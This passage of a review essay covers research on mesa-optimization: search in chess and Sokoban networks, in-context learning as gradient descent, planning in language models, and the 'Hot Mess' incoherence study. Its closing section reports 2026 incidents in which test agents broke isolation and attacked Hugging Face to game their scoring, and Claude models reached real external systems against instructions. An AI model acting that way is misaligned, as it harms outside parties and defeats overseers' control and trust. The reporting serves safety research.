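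In another experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked information about what a piece could do after its third move. In 60 percent of the longer puzzles they tested, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. So the network seems to represent a future move and use some of its consequences.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult positions that the researchers selected for the purpose. They followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so both lines seem to influence the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and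 seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to detect.

Cruz could not determine whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. One component responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it came up in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The component could be performing one step of a look-ahead procedure that the network reuses, or it could be recognizing a pattern that the network has learned at several distances.

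### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can also look ahead successfully without using the result in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but its final output was a different move. By comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

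When they repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead appeared to work normally. But the later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved before.

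The network's training target doesn't explain the mistakes. The network learns to match the results of a hand-written tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93 percent of its effort to the correct move. The network had probably learned a preference for safety that worked in ordinary games but was wrong in these positions.

These results make it harder to predict a network's behavior by finding its search. Like the imagined predictor of beginners' chess moves, Leela's network contains a look-ahead that doesn't determine its output by itself. A researcher who examined only the look-ahead would predict a sacrifice when the network actually plays a quiet move.

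### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC that learns the game from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or a model of the rules. It runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps its activations between actions. The 2019 paper predicted that this kind of design would favor search.

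In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level.

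To test whether the paths affected the agent's actions, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They used the probes' weights to change the activations so that the network represented the long route as its plan. Making this change in the third layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of a similar size did so in only 27.8 and 4.1 percent. The evidence that the agent evaluated its plans was weaker and consisted mainly of examples in which it seemed to plan a blocked route and then switch to a better one.

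Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, even though every step lowered its reward. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to plan.

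Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and choosing the plan with the highest value. They couldn't find a value for each plan or a mechanism that compared plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search in this sense.

A year later, a paper from an overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described such a mechanism. The network stores its plans in *channels*, grids with one number for each square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. From there, the process works as follows:

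- The network marks the first steps of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
- Its weights extend these routes a little at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- A wall produces a negative number, which the same weights pass back along the route until they have erased the last few steps.
- If two routes leave a box in different directions, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

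When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active. Erasing the information the path channels carried from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the remaining channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

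The paper compares the numbers in these channels to estimates of how good each move is. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the numbers don't reflect length at all. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

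Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist and that this network is one. It is the best example so far, because it generates several routes, compares them and acts on the one it selects. Whether it meets the whole 2019 definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective. Its preference for short routes, for instance, is a side effect of how fast the routes grow, and the network doesn't represent it as a score.

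### Which parts of a search have researchers found?

The studies support the various parts of internal search to different degrees:

| Study | Future moves | Comparison | Evaluation | Readable or changeable objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes | Not tested | Uses some consequences of a future move | Not found |
| Cruz, chess | Yes, up to the seventh | Some evidence | Unclear | Not found |
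| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Yes, even when it plays another move | Not tested directly | Other preferences can outweigh look-ahead | Only a general preference for safety |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | In examples | In examples | Not found |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | Yes | No mechanism found | No value found | Not found |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | Yes | Yes, between routes | Partly, by strength of activation | Value-like numbers, but no separate objective |

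Both games are favorable places to look for search, so these results don't settle the argument about gradient descent. Sokoban levels vary as much as the randomized mazes that Vendrov treated as an exception, and the DRC network can repeat its calculations. Leela's network can't, so its look-ahead is more surprising. But it is trained to predict the results of a tree search, which encourages it unusually directly to learn something similar. Neither case shows how often search would appear in networks trained on other kinds of tasks.

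The evidence is weakest for an objective that someone could change. The Sokoban interventions altered a box's route, but the agent's goal was still to put boxes on targets. Some of the network's channels mark where the targets are, so writing a false target into them might send a box to the wrong square. But that would only give the agent false information about the board, without changing its goal. None of these studies redirected a network's planning to a new goal, such as clearing every box off the targets.

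## Do language models run an optimization algorithm when they read a prompt?

Given a few product reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label, a language model will usually supply a suitable label. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as learning from examples in the input without any update to the parameters. What the model learns exists only in its activations and is lost when the prompt is removed. One proposed explanation is that the layers of a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples.

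### One gradient step by hand

Suppose a prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, and the model must give the output for 3. If the rule is $y = wx$, the right weight is $w = 2$ and the answer is 6.

Gradient descent can find the weight by reducing the squared error on the examples:

$$L(w) = \tfrac14\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right]$$

The slope is $\tfrac12[(w-2) + 2(2w-4)]$, which is $-5$ at $w = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the weight from 0 to 1. The prediction for the input 3 is then 3, halfway to the right answer.

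A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. For each token, attention scores how relevant every other token is, multiplies each one's information (its *value*) by its score, and adds up the results. Ordinary attention turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, while a simplified version called *linear* attention uses the raw scores.

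Let each example be one token that holds both its input and its output. Let the score be the product of the example's input and the new input, 3, and let the value be the example's output:

| Example | Score | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

The total is 30. If the layer's parameters multiply this by 0.1, which is the learning rate divided by the number of examples, the prediction is 3, exactly as before. The two calculations agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order:

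$$\Big(0.1\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\times 3 \;=\; 0.1\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\times 3)$$

Gradient descent first calculates the new weight (in the brackets on the left) and then applies it to the new input. Attention computes the prediction without calculating that weight.

The layer can also replace the examples' outputs with the errors that remain, 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then adds $0.1 \times (3\times1 + 6\times2) = 1.5$ to the prediction, making it 4.5. A second gradient step gives the same prediction, because it raises the weight to 1.5.

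### Does training find this solution?

This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which von Oswald and colleagues first released in December 2022. To test whether training would produce it, they trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, usually with ten examples each. They generated new problems at every training step, so memorizing answers wouldn't help.

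The trained layer made almost the same predictions as the hand-built one, and both got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. After correcting for a difference in scale, the researchers could average the two sets of parameters without losing performance. This is good evidence that training had found the same algorithm, not just one with similar outputs. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, but they closely matched a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step.

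These networks were trained to learn from examples, whereas language models are mostly trained to predict the next token. So in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and multiplying an item by a hidden matrix and adding a little noise gives the next item. Every sequence has a different matrix, so the network has to estimate the matrix from the earlier items.

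The first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, turning the sequence into input-output pairs. Later layers reduced the squared error on these pairs. In six-layer linear networks, a formula with 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head almost without loss.

The evidence is less direct for complete transformers with ordinary attention. Probes could predict the next item more accurately from the activations of later layers, as one would expect if each layer improved an estimate. The errors of a seven-layer transformer also closely followed those of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. But different algorithms can make similar errors, so this is weaker evidence of the mechanism than the comparison of parameters.

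Both papers call the learned procedure mesa-optimization and cite the 2019 paper for the term. A workshop version of the second paper, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, defines it as a learned process that constructs an internal learning objective and solves it through optimization. This sense of the word, now common in machine learning, doesn't involve plans, actions or goals in the world. The 2023 paper presents its networks as a "toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues described, and says more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

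### A layer with the optimizer built in

If transformers need many layers to approximate the best fit, engineers can save layers by building one that calculates it directly. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues designed such a layer and called it the *mesa-layer*. It finds the weights with the lowest squared error on everything so far, plus a small penalty for large weights. In the example with two pairs, it would calculate

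$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{10}{5+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is tiny, the weight is almost exactly 2 and a single layer predicts almost exactly 6. In the 2023 experiments, a network with just one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer did better than any other model tested.

The name "mesa-layer" is confusing because the layer is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. Engineers wrote its optimization procedure, as they did the tree search in TreeQN, and training determines only what the layer fits.

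The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one token at a time, which made it impractical for large models. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that can process many tokens in parallel during training. This version uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations by repeatedly improving an approximate answer. It can stop when the answer is accurate enough, so some inputs get more steps than others. The paper's language models, which had up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than transformers with the same basic design, but the transformers were better at recalling information from earlier in the input.

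Some language models certainly run an optimization algorithm when they read a prompt, because engineers built one into them. It is much less clear whether ordinary language models have learned to do this.

### When training finds something else

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular parameters to carry out an algorithm. Proving that such parameters exist doesn't prove that training will find them.

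In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this question for a single linear attention layer trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The hidden rule behind each sequence multiplies each number by a factor of size 1, so the numbers never grow or shrink. They proved that if the parameters start at suitable values, and the numbers in the first item are independent and average zero, the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent.

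But one step may not be enough. If the first numbers come from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, no matter how long the sequence is. The layer has to use one learning rate for every sequence. Sequences with large numbers need small steps and contribute most of the error, so training produces a rate that is too low for the other sequences.

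Zheng and colleagues also proved that the layer does not learn plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with a list of ones. Their simulations suggest that it instead learns a preconditioned version, which rescales the data before taking the step.

Deeper transformers may use a faster method. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that it resembles Iterative Newton's method. For the two examples above, this method estimates $1/\sum x_i^2$, which is $1/5$, by repeatedly replacing an estimate $m$ with $2m - 5m^2$. The weight is then $10m$. If both methods start from a weight of 1, they give:

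| Steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 2.000 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step here, while Newton's method squares it (as a fraction of the right answer) and so soon becomes far more accurate. Fu and colleagues compared these methods with predictions read from successive layers of a transformer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

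The two accounts overlap. Fu and colleagues mention later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach similar speeds. Both accounts also say that the network improves an answer step by step to reduce squared error, so choosing between them wouldn't change whether the network counts as an optimizer.

### Do the results apply to real language models?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that pretrained models learn this way. They tested LLaMa-7B, which was trained on ordinary text and is small by today's standards. The hand-built construction would require more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of its matrices to be zero, and LLaMa-7B's matrices are far less sparse than that.

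The order of the examples also matters more than it would if the model were running gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference, but a language model's answers can change when someone rearranges the prompt. The model was more sensitive to order than even the variants of gradient descent in which order can matter.

Shen and colleagues then used gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters on the same examples they had put in prompts. This changed its outputs differently from in-context learning. Training on eight examples gave 42 percent accuracy at sorting news articles. The model needed 512 training examples to reach 69 percent, which was comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in its prompt.

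This is strong evidence against the claim that reading examples is equivalent to training on them, and weaker evidence against the claim that some layers fit a small internal model to the prompt. Shen and colleagues tried adjusting only parts of single layers, but there are too many possible parts to test them all. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

The model may also have less to learn from a prompt than it seems, because it has probably seen many reviews in pre-training and learned to judge them. The examples may only indicate which task to do. *Context Collapse* describes a related account, in which a model averages over the hypotheses that fit its context. *When Context Sticks* (2026) mentions evidence that a few attention heads can carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. A network could identify some tasks this way and fit others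 step by step, so these accounts are compatible.

Researchers still use the optimization account. *When Context Sticks* treats a transformer as a learned optimizer to measure how well it handles a sudden change in the examples partway through a prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In experiments with several language models, the scores shifted outputs toward the higher-scoring answers. But *Learning without training* (2025) notes that studies linking gradient descent to in-context learning in standard transformers have largely used prompts made of input-output pairs, a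 format most prompts don't follow.

### If everything is optimization

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues go much further in *Nested Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), describing a whole model and its training as optimization problems nested inside each other. In their account, training adjusts a linear attention layer's parameters in an outer loop, while the layer stores the current input in an inner loop. They even treat momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that keeps a running total of past slopes, as an inner optimization problem.

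This can be a useful way to design networks, and Behrouz and colleagues used it to develop a new language model called HOPE. But it provides little evidence about whether training *produces* optimizers. With the same two examples, the inner loop of linear attention stores the total of $x_i y_i$, which is 2 after the first example and 10 after the second. Each addition is a gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss $-w x_i y_i$. This is true whatever the layer's parameters are, so a network with random parameters would also count as an optimizer.

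The example also shows how hard it can be to identify an objective from a calculation. Multiplying the stored total by the new input gives 30, the same number that led to the prediction of 3 above. So this calculation is both one step toward lower squared error and two steps toward a lower value of $-w x_i y_i$, a loss that has no minimum. Only further steps would distinguish the two losses, because steps on the squared error shrink as the weight approaches 2, while steps on the other loss don't shrink.

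The experiments with trained layers avoid the first problem, because they found specific parameters that an untrained layer doesn't have.

### Does a regression have anything to do with power-seeking?

The 2022 paper started an argument on an AI safety forum. One commenter accepted that an optimization process was running inside these networks but thought most worries about optimizers didn't apply to it. Power-seeking depends on what a system optimizes, and a function that measures how well a line fits some points doesn't measure what effects an output would have on the world.

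Another commenter replied that the trained transformers met the 2019 definition, which requires internal search but not an objective about the world. If only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't count either. The first commenter said this was a reason to find the definition unhelpful, because it misses most of what makes mesa-optimizers dangerous.

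The first commenter used "optimizer" to mean a system that steers the world, which Skalse distinguishes from a system that solves optimization problems. The second used it to mean a system that searches internally. Each was right about their own sense, but the inner alignment argument needs something closer to the first commenter's, because a harmful outcome requires a system whose objective affects what it does in the world.

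A single layer may not qualify as an optimizer even under the 2019 definition, because its step for squared error is built in and it can't switch to another objective. Someone in the forum asked whether a network would qualify if a prompt could make it switch between three measures of error. The scored prompts that Kaneko and Baldwin studied come closer to this, since changing the scores should change which answers the model favors. But a model could also do that by imitating whichever answers have the highest scores.

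The results do weaken the objection to the safety argument that training would never favor an internal optimization algorithm because such an algorithm would be too inefficient. In these small networks, training did favor one. As another commenter pointed out, this leaves open whether training would favor an algorithm that optimizes for effects in the world over one that optimizes only for accurate prediction.

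The 2023 experiments include a harmless case in which an inner objective stops matching the task. The transformers had learned to treat every two neighboring items as an input and its output, which was right for their training sequences. The researchers then gave them prompts made of separate examples, such as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 for the problem above. The pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 are real examples, but the network's first layer also creates the false pairs 2 → 2 and 4 → 3. The weight that best fits all four pairs is 1.04, so a network that minimized its inner objective perfectly would answer about 3.1 instead of 6. Adding a trained separator token after each example improved the transformers' predictions considerably.

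## Do language models pursue outcomes?

Fitting a line to the examples in a prompt changes nothing outside the network. But language models now also write software, run it, read the error messages and carry on for hours, which looks much more like pursuing an outcome. Whether they do depends partly on what "language model" means, because people use the term for four different things:

- A *pretrained predictor* has been through pre-training only and simply continues text.
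- A *model trained by reinforcement learning* has also learned from scores for its own outputs, such as whether its code passes a set of tests.
- A *model reasoning at length* writes out its working before it answers, and each new token can depend on everything it has written so far.
- An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a command line. Software carries out the actions that the model writes and adds the results to its input.

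The senses of "optimizer" apply to them differently:

| | Searches internally? | Tries several candidates? | Steers by feedback? | Behaves as though it had a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained predictor | Some planning of later words | No, it writes one text | Only from its own text | Whatever target the text implies |
| After reinforcement learning | Possibly more planning | Not in a direct answer | Only from its own text | Often the kind of result that training rewarded |
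| Reasoning at length | In its written working | Yes, when it tests alternatives | From its own checks | Usually a correct answer |
| Agent with tools | In its working and its tools | Yes, where it can repeat an attempt | Yes, from the outside world | Usually the result its task asks for |

A pretrained predictor has no obvious target of its own. If a story describes a chess player trying to win, a good predictor continues it with strong moves, and if the player is losing on purpose, it continues with blunders. Flint's optimizing systems reach the same few states from many starting points, whereas a predictor's output depends on how the text begins. Reinforcement learning makes a model more like Flint's systems. If developers reward any code that passes its tests, the model comes to produce passing code from many different prompts and first attempts.

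### Planning a word or a line ahead

Predicting one token at a time can still require anticipating later tokens. In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of Anthropic's researchers gave the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model must already have some information about the word that will follow.

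Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan across a whole line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model can write a rhyming line. It can *improvise*, writing word by word and finding a rhyme when it gets to the end, or *plan*, choosing the rhyme first and writing the line to fit.

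Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan the last words of lines when it wrote poems. The researchers looked at its *features*, patterns of internal activity that each stand for a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead of "rabbit". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting the feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

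In one study, a language model writing a poem represented two candidate ending words, and the one it settled on shaped the words before it. This is part of an internal search, but the study didn't find a score by which the model compared the candidates. The target was also a word in a poem, not a state of the world.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a representation of a future word as a plan only if the representation causes the model to produce that word (*forward planning*) and also shapes the words leading up to it so that the word fits (*backward planning*). The paper points out that a program can be easy to predict many steps ahead without planning anything, such as one that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

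Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model was consistently good at this task. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and switching off such features made its answers worse. Amplifying such features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fixed many of their mistakes.

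The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which shows some forward planning. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The model mostly started the line without preparing for the rhyme, then looked back for the right sound near the end.

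Other tests give conflicting results for smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of rhyme planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme appears at the line break only as models get larger. On general text, the signal it measures for later words fades steadily the further ahead those words are.

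Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the line-break experiment on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and could not reproduce the result. A word inserted at the line break became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. The intervention changed the rhyme only when applied immediately before the rhyme word, where it could affect the output directly. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the original finding rather than a refutation, because the models were far smaller than in the original experiment and the method could have missed a plan stored in another form.

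Planning does occur inside the network, but in the open models it is short-range and patchy. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn it separately for each task instead of acquiring one general planner. They also suggest that pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still makes its next prediction from the correct text, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake.

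### Searching in writing

Written reasoning lets a transformer continue a search beyond the few steps that fit into one pass through its layers. Suppose a user asks a model to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. The model might write:

1. 8 × 4 = 32 and 32 − 8 = 24, but this leaves out the 7.
2. 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 − 8 + 8 = 28, which is wrong.
3. 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, which uses every number.

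Each pass does very little, such as multiplying two numbers or comparing a result with 24. The text stores the target and the failed attempts. Together, the passes and the text generate options, test them against an explicit objective and keep the one that works, which meets the 2019 definition. No single pass does all of this, so whether the model is a mesa-optimizer here depends on whether "the system" includes its written working. It seems reasonable to include it if the model learned to search this way in training, rather than being programmed to.

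A search written in plain English should be much easier to inspect than one hidden in activations, but the text may not describe what the network is doing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reviews the evidence. In one study, between 30 and 60 percent of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answers. In another, replacing a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant reasoning did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Rows of dots can sometimes replace the written reasoning altogether.

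These findings show that reasoning can look like a search without being one. Everyone agrees that the reasoning improves results, though, and findings about smaller models may not apply to the newest ones. In the number puzzle, a researcher could delete the failed attempts and see whether the model repeats them. If it does, the text was serving as its memory.

### The "hot mess" argument

A model can go wrong at many points in a long chain of reasoning or action. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that fails in this way is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or is a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal.

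Hägele and colleagues start by claiming that language models are dynamical systems, not optimizers, until they undergo reinforcement learning. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the rule adds the next token. Developers have to train such a system to act as an optimizer and to aim at the right thing, and Hägele and colleagues think it is unclear which of these will be more robust.

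They add that systems that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a random point on a line has no chance of falling exactly in the middle. Contrasting optimizers with dynamical systems is a little misleading, because Flint's optimizing systems are dynamical systems too.

To measure the two kinds of failure, the researchers ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

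$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

For example, if the right answer is 10:

| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
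|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

(For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. They also worked as agents on real software problems (SWE-bench), where unit tests checked their work. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so for these they measured only how much the answers varied.

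The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts at the same question had much higher error-incoherence than short ones, although their accuracy was similar, so the effect wasn't only due to harder questions needing more reasoning. In an example chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of staying switched on.

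Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, because averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth. An agent usually can't take ten actions and then carry out their average. A larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly. Hägele and colleagues think this is probably because of better backtracking, which other researchers have seen emerge during training.

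### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimizer. The optimizer moved downhill in steps of fixed length on a bowl-shaped loss with four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^{\mathsf T} A (x-b)$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and $A$ sets the shape of the bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data came from 20,000 runs of the optimizer. Given a position written out in digits, the transformer had to predict the next step. The researchers then started each trained transformer from 4,096 positions and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

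The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so the larger models were right on average but inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

The summary of the work calls this training a "mesa-optimizer", but that doesn't fit the 2019 definition well. The transformer only has to learn which way to step from each position, and it could do this without comparing steps or representing the loss. It is closer to Demski's guided missile, which steers by a formula. The test does fit Flint's definition, because it measures whether many starting points lead to the same target.

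### Criticism and revision

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published soon afterwards, objects that the measure doesn't reflect the total amount of error. If the right answer is 10, a model that alternates between 9.9 and 10.1 gets the maximum score for incoherence, although it is nearly perfect. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer every time is scored as perfectly coherent. A very powerful system could therefore score high on incoherence and still be extremely effective.

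The essay also criticizes the experiment with small transformers. A small transformer that keeps stopping short of the target has a high bias because it lacks ability, not because it is aiming for a different target. The fact that this bias shrinks with size is therefore weak evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal.

The essay quotes an AI model's reply to the "measure zero" argument, written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both, because training doesn't pick systems at random. It is still true that optimization has to come from training, as grammar does. But that is no reason to think training will fail to produce optimization, especially as companies are working hard to build agents that can complete long tasks.

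A commenter added that random behavior is sometimes best. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with equal probability, so a perfect player's moves vary from game to game. Such a player would count as incoherent if the measure compared the moves.

Another commenter defended the research by arguing that a system with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that combination. This argument is right but limited, and the commenter also thought that a well-calibrated account would call the evidence extremely weak.

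One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In the revised online summary, Hägele and colleagues call large transformers "natively" dynamical systems, which is consistent with training turning them into optimizers.

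The incoherence measure compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the actions within a run serve a common end. If an agent settled on a different bad plan each time and carried each one out competently, its errors would be highly incoherent even though it pursued an outcome in every run.

### Agents that kept going

Two sets of incidents in 2026 provide evidence about what happens within long runs. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organization, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated anyway, and about 700 joined the attack.

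Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. They looked for another way to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They divided up the work over several days and tried different approaches rather than just repeating one routine. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful for the coordinator's own plans.

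The agents' behavior doesn't fit a simple objective such as "maximize my own score", because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigators didn't look into it. The agents also had a mistaken model of the world, since they spent days trying to defeat a check that was not in use. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

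In the second set of incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic assessed the incidents in September 2026 and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It attributed the behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real.

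Anthropic also restarted some of the models partway through with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to the changes, and went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it.

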